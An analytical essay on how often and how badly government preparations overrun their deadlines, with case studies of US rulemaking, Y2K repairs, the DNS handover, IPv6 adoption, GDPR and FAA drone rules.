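Many legal scholars believe that US rulemaking has become "ossified", meaning that courts, Congress and the White House have imposed so many requirements that agencies can hardly act. Yackee and Yackee tested this claim in *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), using rules that the Department of the Interior proposed and issued between 1950 and 1990. The department finished most of its 2,718 rules within one year of publishing a draft, and the vast majority within two. In *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), they had found little sign of ossification across all federal agencies from 1983 to 2006. They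 questioned the claim again in *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (2025), using a survey of 1,460 leaders of state agencies.

Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the Interior study counted only the time after a draft rule was published. An agency has often worked on a rule for years by then, partly because courts may reject a final rule that differs too much from the draft. Pierce cited a study of ninety EPA air pollution rules, which took an average of four years before the draft and one and a half years after it. Applying that ratio to the Interior Department, he estimated that most of its rules had taken six to eight years in total. He also objected that most rules are routine, whereas the rules scholars call ossified are the roughly one hundred a year with large economic effects.

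Pierce is right to count the time before the draft, which took up 54 of the 93 months for the OSHA rules. But his estimate of six to eight years applies a ratio from a difficult field to the Interior Department, which has many simple rules. The Regulatory Review's *How Long is Too Long for Legislative Delegation?* (2020) measured the time from law to draft at that department. The median was just over a year when Congress ordered a particular rule, but many years when Congress gave the department only a broad power to make rules. A routine rule that Congress has ordered may therefore take about two years in all, while OSHA's average of almost eight years is a better guide to a rule that affects many industries and ends up in court. Rules for a powerful new technology are more likely to be contested than routine.

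### How often agencies meet their deadlines

*Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* (Atherley, 2015) has the largest count of statutory deadlines. Using the agencies' own entries in a government list of planned rules, Atherley found nearly 2,700 deadlines between 1995 and 2014 with enough information to tell whether they were met. Agencies missed more than 1,400 of them, and met between 46 and 51 percent depending on which kinds of deadline he included. He judged the agencies generously, counting temporary rules as finished and resolving unclear dates in their favour. Legal scholars such as Mastrodimos (2023) and Sylvester (2024), in *Compelling Compliance*, still relied on his total.

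Counts for single laws and years also show many missed deadlines. By June 2012, agencies had missed 47 percent of the deadlines in the 2010 health-care law. An advocacy group found that 78 percent of 159 rules due in 2011 were late. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which reformed financial regulation after the banking crisis, required hundreds of rules. By July 2013, 279 of its deadlines had passed and agencies had finished only 107 of the rules, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

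These shares do not measure the overrun ratio, because a rule that is a week late counts the same as one that is ten years late. The REAL ID Act of 2005, which set federal standards for driving licences, is an extreme case. Sylvester notes that the first deadline for compliance was in 2008 and that the government later moved enforcement to May 2025. That is about 20 years after the Act instead of 3, an overrun ratio of nearly 7. Some required rules never appear, according to *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*. But Roll Call's *Federal Agencies Missed 1400 Regulatory Deadlines* (2015) reported that the postal regulator completed a new set of rules well before its 18-month deadline.

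Many statutory deadlines are too short. Atherley found that a surprising number required action within two years, or 730 days. Agencies take 500 to 600 days on average to turn a published draft into a final rule, which would leave about four to eight months to study the subject and write the draft. At the Interior Department, studying and drafting took more than a year even when Congress had ordered a particular rule.

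Deadlines still appear to make agencies act faster, but only modestly (Gersen and O'Connell, *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, 2008). OSHA averaged 55 months per rule for the nine rules with dates set by Congress or a court, against about 100 months for the other 49. The deadlines do not account for the whole difference, because Congress also excused OSHA from some of the usual procedures for at least three of the nine.

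### The arithmetic of dependent steps

Most preparations need several things to be ready at once. Suppose a law depends on a technical standard, a regulator and trained assessors, and each has a 70 percent chance of being on time. If the chances are independent, so that a delay in one does not make a delay in another more likely, the chance that all three are on time is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343

or about 34 percent. The people in charge of each part can honestly report that they will probably be on time, although the law as a whole will probably be late. For the law to have a 70 percent chance, each part would need a chance of about 89 percent.

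In practice one event, such as a budget cut, a late amendment or a change of government, can delay all the parts together. Suppose such an event happens one time in five and makes everything late, and that otherwise each part has an independent 87.5 percent chance of being on time. Each part still has a 70 percent chance overall (0.8 × 0.875), but the chance that all three are on time rises from 34 percent to 54 percent (0.8 × 0.875³). The chance that all three are late also rises, from under 3 percent to 20 percent. Shared causes make complete success and complete failure both more likely. If every delay had the same cause, all three parts would be on time 70 percent of the time.

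Often one step cannot begin until another has ended. Nobody can train assessors in a standard before a committee has finished it, a problem that has arisen under the European Union's AI law. If each of three steps has a 70 percent chance of finishing on time when the one before it did, and no chance when it did not, the last has a 34 percent chance. Delays also accumulate. When the standard comes six months late and the training takes as long as planned, the assessors are six months late too. Finishing another step early could make up the time, but early finishes are uncommon. Students told Buehler and colleagues that they completed about three-quarters of their projects on the day of the deadline.

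A plan can run late even when every estimate in it is right on average. For example, three independent tasks might start together, each equally likely to take 10, 12 or 14 months. The project is finished only when the slowest task is, which takes 13.3 months on average. A planner might still promise it in 12 months, because that is the average for each task.

### Whether a deadline is a forecast

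A legislator who expects a rule to take four years can write a two-year deadline into the law to pressure the agency, hoping to get the rule in three. The agency then misses the deadline even though nobody misjudged how long the rule would take.

There is good evidence that Congress uses deadlines in this way. *A Race for the Regs*, a study of laws from 1995 to 2014, reports that Congress imposes more deadlines when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, and suggests that the majority wants to fix its policies in place before it loses power. Washington Monthly calls the deadlines "essentially nonbinding" because an agency that misses one faces few consequences. Courts can be stricter, and Atherley found that agencies met nearly 80 percent of court-ordered deadlines. Agencies therefore probably miss some statutory deadlines because of priorities rather than poor estimates.

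The objection holds for the tallies of statutory deadlines, including the deadlines Congress gave the FAA for drones. The tallies show that dates in laws are unreliable, but not how long anyone expected the work to take. Evidence that those expectations were wrong has to come from forecasts by the people doing the work. An overrun ratio based on a statutory date is still useful to a company or school deciding whether to rely on that date.

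| Dates | Who set them | Share met |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory deadlines for US rules, 1995–2014 | Congress | 46–51% |
| Court deadlines for US rules | Courts | Nearly 80% |
| Deadlines for students' school projects | Someone other than the student | 81% |
| Forecasts for the same school projects | The students | 39% |
| Expected dates for draft EPA rules, 1989–1992 | The EPA | 14% |

The school projects show the difference between a deadline and a forecast most clearly. Buehler and colleagues' second study included 62 students with an outside deadline, which was 12.9 days away on average. The students expected to finish in 5.9 days and took 11.0, though most still met the deadline.

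The EPA figure comes from *Reinventing the Regulatory Agenda* (Groseclose 1994). Twice a year, the EPA publishes a list of the dates on which it expects to issue draft and final rules. Groseclose compared the entries for Clean Air Act rules in seven issues of this list, from October 1989 to October 1992. At the time, the agency described its dates as "honest estimates" and not commitments. It missed 86 percent of its dates for draft rules, by almost five months on average. It also revised more than 80 percent of the dates, and each revision added almost six months on average. A typical revised rule was therefore hardly closer to publication than it had been in the previous issue, six months earlier.

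The EPA postponed and missed its own dates about as often for rules without statutory deadlines as for the 44 percent that had them, so pressure from Congress does not explain these misses. But the EPA may have known its dates were unrealistic, and Groseclose himself doubted that they were honest. The figures also cover only one office over three years, and for two of those years it was carrying out a 1990 law that had greatly increased its work.

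Agencies sometimes go further and write binding deadlines for themselves into their own regulations. Outsiders can enforce these deadlines in court, yet agencies miss some of them too, according to *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines*. An agency gains little by binding itself to a date it expects to miss, so misjudgement is a more likely explanation for missing these deadlines than for missing those set by Congress.

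## The internet, 1995 to 2026: one date that was met and two that were not

The US government had almost all of its most important systems ready by 1 January 2000, when many computer programs were going to misread the year. Nobody could postpone that date, whereas an agency can usually extend a deadline it set itself. Two other preparations from the same period ran far past their dates. The government planned to give up its control over internet names by September 2000, but didn't do so until October 2016. Engineers chose a new kind of internet address in 1995, expecting the world to adopt it before the old addresses ran out. The central stock of old addresses ran out in 2011, and in 2026 at most about half of internet users can use the new kind.

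### The year 2000 repair

Many older programs saved memory by storing only the last two digits of a year, so they could not distinguish 2000 from 1900. This mattered most in programs that calculated with dates. A pension program, for example, would calculate the age of someone born in 1935 as 99 − 35 = 64 in 1999, but as 00 − 35 = −35 in 2000. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (1999) tried to concentrate its checks on systems with many such calculations. Each correction was usually simple, but programmers had to find and change every place where a program used a date, test the whole system, and check that it could still exchange data with other organisations.

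Governments began preparing for the year 2000 about four years ahead. The US government counted its spending from 1996, the year Britain set up its first task force. In February 1998 only 35 percent of the US government's critical systems were ready, according to White House (1999) testimony to Congress. By then Franklin Raines, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), had given agencies an interim deadline of 31 March 1999 to have every critical system repaired, tested and back in operation. The White House described that date as well ahead of many private companies' schedules. Barr (1999), in *Meeting the Deadline, Mostly*, wrote that officials had set the deadline 16 months beforehand.

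| Date of count | Critical systems ready |
|---|---|
| February 1998 | 35% |
| December 1998 | 61% |
| February 1999 | 79% |
| 31 March 1999 (interim target: 100%) | 92% |
| June 1999 | 93% |
| Mid-December 1999 | 99.9% |

The government narrowly missed the interim target. Nextgov's *Y2K czar declares feds will be ready for 2000* (1999) reported that 92 percent of 6,123 systems were finished, and GAO (1999) counted 11 agencies that still had work to do. Part of the last month's rise in the percentage came from counting fewer systems. Nextgov's *OMB report* (1999) had put the total at 6,399 a few weeks earlier, and the same number of finished systems would have been 88 percent of that.

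John Koskinen, who led the work for President Bill Clinton, expected agencies to have the rest back in service by the summer. But the share had risen by only one percentage point by the White House's next report in June. Eight systems remained in mid-December, most of them for internal administration, according to the White House's *11th Quarterly Report*. The complete job therefore took at least 24 months instead of 16, an overrun ratio of at least 1.5. The overrun did little harm because Raines had set the target nine months before the real deadline.

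The government met the real date partly by spending more. Washington Technology's *Year 2000* (1999) reported that OMB's cost estimate rose from under $4.8 billion in April 1998 to $6.8 billion a year later. In December 1999, Government Executive's *Agencies are 99.9 percent ready for year 2000* (1999) reported an estimate of $8.4 billion for 1996 to 2000, at least 1.75 times the April 1998 figure.

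The immovable date helped because no agency head could win an extension, and any failure would have been public on a day everyone knew in advance. Koskinen said all the agencies had made the repair their first priority. OMB reported their progress to Congress every quarter, and agencies had until 30 September 1999 to write contingency plans in case systems failed anyway. Officials also limited the target to critical systems. But the work suited a fixed date unusually well, because each agency could repair its own computers without waiting for the rest of the world to change, and an agency that did nothing would have been the first to suffer.

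Very little went wrong on the day, which started an argument about whether the work had been necessary. Sceptics such as the Australian economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries and small firms that had done far less also had few problems. They thought most organisations could have waited and repaired whatever broke. Defenders of the work reply that those who started late were often using software that suppliers had already corrected.

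The fault was real. In early 2000 a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong Down's syndrome screening results. The sceptics' comparison suggests that much of the spending on minor systems was unnecessary, but it is weak evidence about large tax or benefits systems, because few governments left those unrepaired.

### The handover of the domain name system

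The domain name system translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses computers use to find one another. A central list called the root zone contains all the top-level domains, such as .com, .org and .fr, and thirteen root servers hold copies of it. Whoever controls the list decides which top-level domains exist and who runs them. In the 1990s the US government controlled it through contracts. Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, allocated blocks of addresses under a Defense Department contract, while Network Solutions, a company, registered .com names and kept the master copy of the list.

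On 1 July 1997 Clinton told the Commerce Department to privatize the domain name system. The internet had become commercial and international, and many users disliked Network Solutions' monopoly. The department collected more than 430 comments, published a draft in January 1998 and then collected more than 650 further comments. It issued the final policy on 10 June 1998 through its telecommunications branch, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA).

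NTIA's *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998) called for a new non-profit corporation, which the government would oversee until it was stable. The government preferred to end its oversight before 2000 and gave 30 September 2000 as the "outside" date. Many commenters had asked for a faster timetable.

The founders of the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) incorporated it on 30 September 1998, less than four months after the policy appeared. The government took longer to withdraw. In a letter thirteen months after the policy, the Commerce Department agreed with a congressional committee that the new body needed protection from capture by a "self-interested faction". The department extended its agreement with ICANN in 2000 and several times afterwards, and repeatedly renewed a separate contract covering the root zone and the address blocks.

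ICANN (2016) described the handover as under way since 1998, but for part of that time the U.S. government had stopped trying to complete it. In 2005 the George W. Bush administration announced that it would keep its role in approving changes to the root zone.

The last stage began in March 2014, when the NTIA asked ICANN to bring together internet users, companies and engineers to plan the end of the government's role. The contract was due to expire in September 2015, but the planning took longer, so the NTIA extended the contract by a year. According to ARIN's *NTIA Announces Intention to Allow the IANA Functions Contract to Expire*, ICANN reported in August 2016 that the necessary tasks were complete or would be by the end of the contract.

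Critics in Congress called the handover a giveaway that could let authoritarian governments seize control, and four states sued to stop it. A federal court in Texas refused to block it. *Statement of Assistant Secretary Strickling on IANA Functions Contract* (Strickling, 2016) announced the court's decision on 1 October 2016, the day the contract expired. On 20 October the NTIA gave up its last power, to authorise each change to the root zone.

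The 1998 policy allowed just under 28 months to the outside date, and the contract ended after almost 220 months:

overrun ratio = 220 ÷ 28 ≈ 8

The ratio is almost 12 when measured against the end of 1999, the government's preferred date. Both figures exaggerate how badly officials misjudged the work, because they include years in which the government did not want to finish it. The stage that began in 2014 took about 30 months instead of 18. That ratio, about 1.7, is a better guide to how long such a task takes when the government wants to finish it. Missing a deadline also did no immediate harm, because internet names worked as well under the contract as they did after it.

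### The move to IPv6

Computers send data across the internet to numerical addresses. IPv4, the address format in use since the early 1980s, has addresses of 32 binary digits, which allows about 4.3 billion of them. Its replacement, IPv6, uses 128 digits and allows more than 3.4 × 10³⁸ addresses, according to Nextgov's *OMB to Agencies* (2020).

In August 1990 engineers projected that one popular size of internet address block would run out by March 1994. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, gained time with a scheme that matched block sizes more closely to users' needs. It also began looking for a replacement for the existing internet protocol, and in January 1995 *The Recommendation for the IP Next Generation Protocol* (Bradner and Mankin, 1995) proposed IPv6.

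Bradner and Mankin, who directed the search, had compared the time needed to deploy a replacement with the time left before IPv4 addresses ran out. A working group had projected that this would happen between 2005 and 2011. The IETF could include improvements beyond a longer address only if deployment would take less time than that. Bradner and Mankin acknowledged that the projection was uncertain, but judged that there was time for extra features even after allowing for development, testing and deployment. Their reasoning implies a lead time of less than 16 years, and perhaps less than 10.

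Geoff Huston is chief scientist of APNIC, the organisation that distributes internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. Huston (2025), in *What's going on with IPv6?*, recalls that in the early 1990s nobody could conceive of the move to IPv6 taking more than five years. He was writing three decades later, so his recollection deserves less weight than the 1995 document.

Forecasts of the IPv4 address shortage were accurate. In October 2008, Huston's newsletter, The ISP Column (2008), predicted that the central pool of addresses would be empty in February 2011, and it emptied at the start of that year. The IETF had published a complete specification of IPv6, the replacement for IPv4, in December 1998, yet only 0.5 percent of users had it in 2012.

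By December 2026 almost 32 years had passed since the recommendation, and the move was still unfinished. The overrun ratio is at least 2 if the assumed lead time was 16 years, and more than 6 if it was five. Engineers knew years ahead roughly when the addresses would run out, and no official could postpone that date either. An immovable date alone therefore cannot explain why the year 2000 repair succeeded.

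### Why a finished standard was not enough

APNIC's *The IPv6 transition* (2024) attributes the slow start mainly to weak incentives. IPv6 was not faster, more versatile or more secure than IPv4. A company that adopted it had to pay for the change and gained nothing it could charge customers for. The company also had to keep running IPv4, because devices that use only IPv4 cannot communicate directly with devices that use only IPv6. The main benefit was protection against a future shortage of addresses, and companies gave that little weight.

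Everyone also had a reason to wait for someone else. Software makers gained nothing by supporting IPv6 if computers could not use it. Computer makers gained nothing if internet providers did not carry it, and providers gained nothing if no computers or software used it. Operating system makers moved first, but their customers' computers still had to connect through IPv4 networks. Engineers found ways to wrap IPv6 messages inside IPv4 ones to cross those networks. With one method 20 to 30 percent of connections failed, and with another about 40 percent did, which hurt the reputation of IPv6 itself.

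Meanwhile, address sharing made the shortage bearable. A home router using network address translation (NAT) gives each device a private address and sends all their traffic out under one public address. It numbers each connection so it can pass replies to the right device. Internet providers can do the same for many households at once. Websites can share addresses too, because a browser names the site it is requesting when it makes a secure connection. By late 2024, about 20 billion devices were using some 3 billion IPv4 addresses, or about seven per address. A company could install NAT on its own and benefit immediately, whereas IPv6 was of little use until others had it.

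IPv6 adoption rose once it became cheaper. Fourth-generation mobile networks could carry both IPv4 and IPv6 at no extra cost, and the share of users with IPv6 grew from 0.5 percent in 2012 to 17.4 percent at the start of 2018. New companies that had invested little in IPv4, such as the Indian mobile operator Reliance Jio, often found it cheaper to build on IPv6. In the United States, the share stayed level from mid-2019 to late 2024.

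### Federal targets for IPv6

The US government tried to supply the missing incentive by ordering its own agencies to move.

| Order | Target | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Agencies' main networks able to carry IPv6 | June 2008 | Largely met, but few agencies then used it |
| 2010 | Public websites and other public services on IPv6 | September 2012 | Most missed it |
| 2010 | Internal systems that contact the internet on IPv6 | September 2014 | Not completed |
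| 2020 | 80% of networked equipment on IPv6 alone | September 2025 | No agency had announced success by October 2025 |

The 2008 target was much easier than the later ones because agencies could meet it by showing that test messages got through. eWeek's *White House Sets IPv6 Adoption Timeline for Federal Agencies* describes the 2010 order, which also required each agency to name a manager for the transition. Ten years later, OMB (2020) still had to tell agencies to ensure, by fiscal 2023, that new systems could use IPv6 when installed.

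The result for 2025 comes from HSToday's *If Not Now, When?*, an article by a former co-chair of the federal IPv6 task force. It relies on a missing announcement, which is weaker evidence than a count, but an audit of the IRS found similar problems. The Treasury's inspector for tax administration, TIGTA (2024), reported that contracting officers had not consistently checked 8 of 12 technology purchases for IPv6. Equipment that cannot use IPv6 adds to what the agency must later replace.

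HSToday attributes the failure to old systems, tight budgets, a shortage of trained staff, incomplete products from suppliers, a cautious culture and the lack of any penalty. The article still calls the timetable realistic, which is hard to accept because so many of these obstacles existed when OMB set it.

In 1999 agencies repaired 92 percent of their critical systems for the year 2000 by the target date the same budget office had set. They expected their computers to fail if they did nothing, whereas everything still worked at an agency that ignored IPv6. The article recommends quarterly public reports, which were already part of the year 2000 effort, and consequences for managers.

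### How far adoption has come

The share of Google's users reaching its services over IPv6 passed half for the first time on 28 March 2026, when Google measured it at 50.10 percent (Ford, *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority*, 2026). APNIC's own measure was 42 percent in April. APNIC weights each country by its estimated number of internet users, and suggests that this accounts for most of the gap (*Google hits 50% IPv6*, 2026). IPv6 use ranges from 73 percent in France to 10 percent in Spain and 4 percent in Egypt. Brazil reached 60 percent on 28 October, according to Telecompaper's *Brazil achieves milestone as 60% of internet users adopt IPv6*.

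IPv6's share of traffic can be much lower than its share of users. *我国IPv6活跃用户数达8.69亿* (宫, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, put IPv6 at 34.55 percent of all network traffic in China in June 2026. According to the same official figures, 77 percent of Chinese internet users were active on IPv6 in December 2025. Huston had put the share at 45 percent in April 2025. Eight months of growth cannot explain that gap, so the two counts probably define a user differently. China exceeded all eight of its main IPv6 targets for 2021 to 2025, according to the official report. Governments that can direct network operators may therefore find such dates easier to meet, although the officials were assessing their own plan.

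APNIC does not consider the slow pace a failure. No one is in charge of the internet, and companies that had invested heavily in IPv4 had good reason to keep using it. One reader of APNIC's 2024 article objected that address sharing makes it hard for ordinary devices to connect directly, which strengthens the large companies that sit between them. Huston replied that he shared some of this frustration and agreed that the internet had become "massively centralised", but he saw no one with the power to reverse it.

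Both positions are reasonable because they assume different aims. One assumes the aim was to let the internet keep growing, and NAT achieved much of that, just as the guidelines for genetic engineering removed much of the need for a federal law. The other assumes the aim was an address for every device, which remains far off. Huston extended the 2020 to 2024 trend in a straight line and found that IPv6 would reach every user only in late 2045, half a century after the recommendation.

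### General privacy law

The spread of the internet also led governments to consider general laws on personal data. The European Union had a 1995 directive, which each member state had written into its own law differently. In January 2012 the European Commission proposed replacing it with a single regulation that would apply two years after it entered into force. Members of the European Parliament proposed almost 4,000 amendments. In 2013 the commissioner in charge still hoped for a deal before the May 2014 elections, but the Parliament and the Council did not adopt the General Data Protection Regulation until April 2016.

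The regulation applied from 25 May 2018, two years after it entered into force, as planned, so that stage had an overrun ratio of 1. Legislators took 51 of the 76 months between proposal and application. However, of the 24 regulators that answered a Reuters survey in May 2018, 17 said they still lacked the money, or would at first lack the legal powers, to do their new job.

The US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, asked Congress in May 2000 for a law setting basic privacy standards for commercial websites. It had relied on companies to regulate themselves, but it found in surveys that too few did so adequately. The commission's next chairman withdrew the request in October 2001, preferring to enforce existing laws.

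Congress has passed privacy laws for particular kinds of data, such as medical records, but more than 26 years after the request it has not passed a general one. No one had set a date for it. California passed a general privacy law in 2018, and about twenty states now have one.

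## Drones, 2012 to 2026: integration promised by 2015

In February 2012 Congress ordered the government to integrate civil drones into US airspace by 30 September 2015. The FAA allowed routine commercial flights in 2016, but only for small drones that stay within the pilot's sight. In December 2026 it still had no final rule for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight, such as long-distance deliveries.

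### What Congress meant by integration

President Barack Obama signed the FAA Modernization and Reform Act on 14 February 2012. It required the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the FAA, to write a plan for the "safe integration" of civil drones by a 2015 deadline. *Conference Report on H.R. 658, FAA Reauthorization and Reform Act of 2012* (2012), printed in the Congressional Record, defines nine terms in its drone provisions but does not define "integration".

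Readers of the law understood "integration" differently. Brookings (2012) described the goal as "much wider domestic operation" of drones by a fixed date, while Fredericks (2012), writing in an aviation magazine the day after the signing, called it full integration. FAA officials later took a narrower view, expecting that by the deadline they would have a rule for small drones, working test sites and one approved ground-based system for avoiding collisions. The Transportation Department's inspector general, who audits the FAA, answered that this would not be full, safe integration.

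The Act set a deadline of 14 December 2015 for the final rule needed to carry out the plan, eleven weeks after integration was supposed to be complete. So legislators probably did not choose the 2015 integration date by adding up the time each step would take.

### The 2014 audit

The Act set deadlines for 17 drone provisions. The FAA had completed eight of them by January 2014, according to the inspector general's testimony, *FAA's Implementation of the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012* (Scovel 2014). The dates listed there show that all eight were late. The ninth, a working test site, followed in April, 14 months late.

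| Task, counted from February 2012 | Time allowed | Time taken | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with other agencies to speed up flight approvals | 90 days | 384 days | 4.3 |
| Choice of six test sites | 180 days | 685 days | 3.8 |
| Decision on whether some drones could fly before the rules were ready | 180 days | 521 days | 2.9 |
| First test site in operation | 12 months | 26 months | 2.2 |
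| Five-year roadmap | 12 months | 21 months | 1.7 |
| Guidance for drones flown by public agencies | 270 days | 343 days | 1.3 |

The median overrun ratio for all nine tasks is about 2. Most of the tasks were plans, agreements and guidance that needed no new technology, so technical difficulty cannot explain the whole delay. For example, the White House budget office made the FAA rewrite much of the roadmap. The FAA also told Scovel that the roadmap's dates were not "commitments".

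*FAA Faces Significant Barriers to Safely Integrate Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, published by the DOT Office of Inspector General in June 2014, gives the fullest account of what delayed the harder tasks that remained. Experts told the auditors that the most pressing technical problem was avoiding collisions. An airplane pilot must watch for other aircraft and steer clear of them, but a drone has nobody on board to look. The FAA had worked with an advisory committee for over nine years, more than twice as long as Congress allowed for the whole integration, without reaching agreement on performance standards for drones.

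Radio links between drones and their operators were also unreliable. In August 2010 the Navy lost contact with an unmanned helicopter, which flew into restricted airspace around Washington. Another drone lost its link at 20,000 feet and descended 1,000 feet without permission from air traffic control.

The FAA had no design standards for civil drones, so it could not certify new models. It approved two in July 2013, but only under a rule meant for surplus military aircraft, and it restricted both to flights over water in the Arctic.

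Air traffic controllers lacked standard procedures and training for drones, and kept other aircraft away from them. In a 2012 simulation of small and medium-sized airports, adding four drones increased controllers' workload and led to more aborted landings. The FAA did not expect to finish closing the gaps in training and guidance until September 2015, the month integration was due.

FAA officials had planned to publish a draft of the small-drone rule in 2011 but did not do so until February 2015. They blamed the delay mainly on concerns about privacy. Congress contributed to the delay by ordering a study of drones and privacy in its 2014 spending law.

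The FAA also pointed to budget cuts and a three-week government shutdown, according to Associated Press' *Drone access to US skies faces significant hurdles* (2014). The shutdown was too short to explain why tasks ran a year late. A more serious obstacle was that the FAA's new drone office and its air traffic staff took well over a year to agree on who was responsible for what.

### One rule at a time

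The Act let the department approve some low-risk drones before the rules were ready. The FAA used this power in September 2014 to exempt six film and photography companies from the usual requirements, and then granted thousands more exemptions one by one.

The FAA published its small-drone rule in June 2016, almost two years after it was due in August 2014. The rule covers drones under 55 pounds (25 kg) that stay within the pilot's sight. A later audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General noted that the rule did not allow flights beyond sight or over people, both of which the industry valued highly, but let the FAA waive these limits. According to *The Great Drone Debate* (Daleo, 2026), nearly half a million people have qualified as pilots under the rule.

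Congress may have set the 2014 deadline only to apply pressure, but the FAA also made its own forecast. In February 2014, its officials planned to issue the rule by the end of September 2015, about 20 months later. They took 29 months, an overrun ratio of about 1.4. This delay is better evidence of misjudgement than the missed statutory deadline, because the officials already knew about the obstacles when they made their plan.

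Remote identification requires a drone to broadcast its identity and position, so that police can find the operator. According to the U.S. Code, the requirement dates from an Act of July 2016, which gave the FAA about two years to issue rules or guidance. The FAA published the rule in January 2021. Pilots had to comply from September 2023, but the FAA delayed full enforcement until March 2024.

The rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight has taken the longest. The FAA began work on it in 2021. On 16 May 2024 Congress ordered it to publish a proposal within four months and a final rule within 16 months of the proposal. The proposal appeared on 7 August 2025, nearly 11 months late and a month after a deadline that President Donald Trump had set. The final rule was due on 7 December 2026. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported the next day that the FAA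 had missed that date too. The White House had been reviewing the rule since 10 July.

| Task and starting point | Assumed lead time | Actual lead time | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-drone rule published, from February 2012 | 30 months | 52 months | 1.7 |
| Remote identification rule published, from July 2016 | 24 months | 54 months | 2.3 |
| Proposed rule for flights beyond sight, from May 2024 | 4 months | 15 months | 3.7 |
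| Final rule for flights beyond sight, from May 2024 | 20 months | Unfinished after almost 31 months | At least 1.5 |

On 8 December 2026 the final rule was officially one day late. But Congress had tied the final rule's deadline to the publication of the proposal, so the FAA gained almost 11 months by publishing the proposal late. If it had published the proposal on time, the final rule would have been due in January 2026.

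### Which aircraft should give way

Part of the delay came from a conflict between drone companies and the pilots of other aircraft. Right of way in the air has long depended largely on how easily an aircraft can manoeuvre, so an airplane must give way to a balloon. Small drones must currently give way to all other aircraft.

The FAA proposed that drones flying beyond their pilots' sight should have priority over crewed aircraft. But a crewed aircraft would keep its priority if it was broadcasting its position, taking off or landing, or flying in the airspace around busy airports or over the most densely populated areas. More than half of about 3,100 comments discussed this change, according to the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026). The FAA reopened the comment period for two weeks in January 2026, almost four months after it first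 closed.

The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA 2025) objected that pilots cannot give way to drones they cannot see. It cited a 2017 Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University study, which estimated that a pilot's chance of spotting a small drone near an airport was far below 50 percent in every case, and well under 10 percent for drones of the size hobbyists fly. Crop dusters, medical helicopters and firefighting aircraft often fly as low as drones do. AOPA pointed out elsewhere that more than 17,000 American aircraft have no electrical system and so cannot carry the standard broadcasting equipment. The association wanted drones to detect every aircraft, broadcasting or not, and wanted the drone industry to bear the cost.

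A drone can already pick up signals from aircraft that broadcast them, but it needs cameras, microphones or radar to detect the others. In interviews for GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), one drone company objected that extra sensors make a drone heavier and so more dangerous in a collision. Researchers said that cameras have trouble telling aircraft from birds, and that microphones pick up wind and road traffic.

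AOPA has the stronger argument on safety, because a duty to give way protects nobody if the pilot cannot see the drone. But sensors on every drone could make some flights too expensive, so the FAA has to decide which side pays. A cheap portable transmitter for crewed aircraft would make that choice easier. AVweb's *Industry Groups Weigh In on FAA BVLOS Rulemaking* reported wide support for such devices among pil groups and drone groups. However, the FAA has not yet defined requirements for them. It did define an earlier type of low-cost beacon, but no manufacturer has built one.

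Congress could have foreseen the dispute when it set the 2024 deadlines, which allowed four months for a proposal. An FAA advisory committee had recommended a similar change in March 2022, and AOPA and other pilots' groups had formally dissented, citing safety concerns.

### How late integration is

Congress allowed 43 months from the signing of the Act to the end of September 2015. By early December 2026 about 178 months had passed. If integration includes routine flights beyond the pilot's sight, it is still unfinished:

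overrun ratio = 178 ÷ 43 ≈ 4.1, as a minimum

The small-drone rule took effect in August 2016, 54 months after the signing. If that rule counts as the end of preparation, the ratio falls to 54 ÷ 43, or about 1.3, and the preparation was about 11 months late. Otherwise, it is still unfinished and more than 11 years late.

The higher figure fits the Act better. Congress ordered a small-drone rule separately, with an earlier deadline, so it must have meant something more by integration. The lower figure is more useful to a photographer or a roof inspector, who could do most of their work under the 2016 rule. Even 178 months may be too short for the broadest meaning of integration, in which drones and crewed aircraft share their positions electronically throughout the airspace. In its planning documents, the FAA forecasts the first parts of such a system for about 2035, and GAO found in February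 2026 that the agency had not set technical milestones for including drones in it.

### Flying without the rules

Even without the rule, operators flew drones beyond the pilot's sight. Approvals for these flights rose from 1,229 in 2020 to 26,870 in 2023, according to DRONELIFE (2025), citing an inspector general's report. GAO counted just over 1,000 waivers by December 2025, so the 26,870 probably includes other kinds of permission. Participants in one FAA trial programme made more than 70,000 flights between 2020 and 2024, including over 48,000 beyond the pilot's sight, according to the Department of Transportation.

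The FAA had not expected drones to spread so fast. In 2014 it forecast about 7,500 active unmanned aircraft within five years. In 2025 it expected more than a million commercial drones by the end of the year, plus almost 1.9 million recreational ones.

Drones have done little recorded harm for the amount they have flown. In October 2025 two Amazon delivery drones hit a construction crane in Arizona, injuring nobody, and the company resumed deliveries two days later. Two collisions with crewed aircraft were more dangerous, though both aircraft landed safely. A hobbyist's drone struck an Army helicopter near New York in 2017, and another hobbyist's drone damaged a firefighting plane over Los Angeles in January 2025. Both hobbyists had flown their drones out of sight without permission, so a rule for authorised operators would probably not have stopped them. But the FAA gave waivers to a limited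 number of operators after reviewing their plans, and their safety record may not hold once out-of-sight flights are routine.

Operators mainly lost money and certainty because of the delay. In 2013 the industry's trade association estimated that the United States would lose more than $10 billion in economic activity for each year of delay. The association had an interest in a high figure, and it assumed that demand would appear as soon as the rules did. In 2015 a lawyer for news photographers complained that the law was moving at a "glacial pace", according to the Reporters Committee, a press freedom group. In December 2026 the trade association said that operators had planned around the date Congress set for the final rule.

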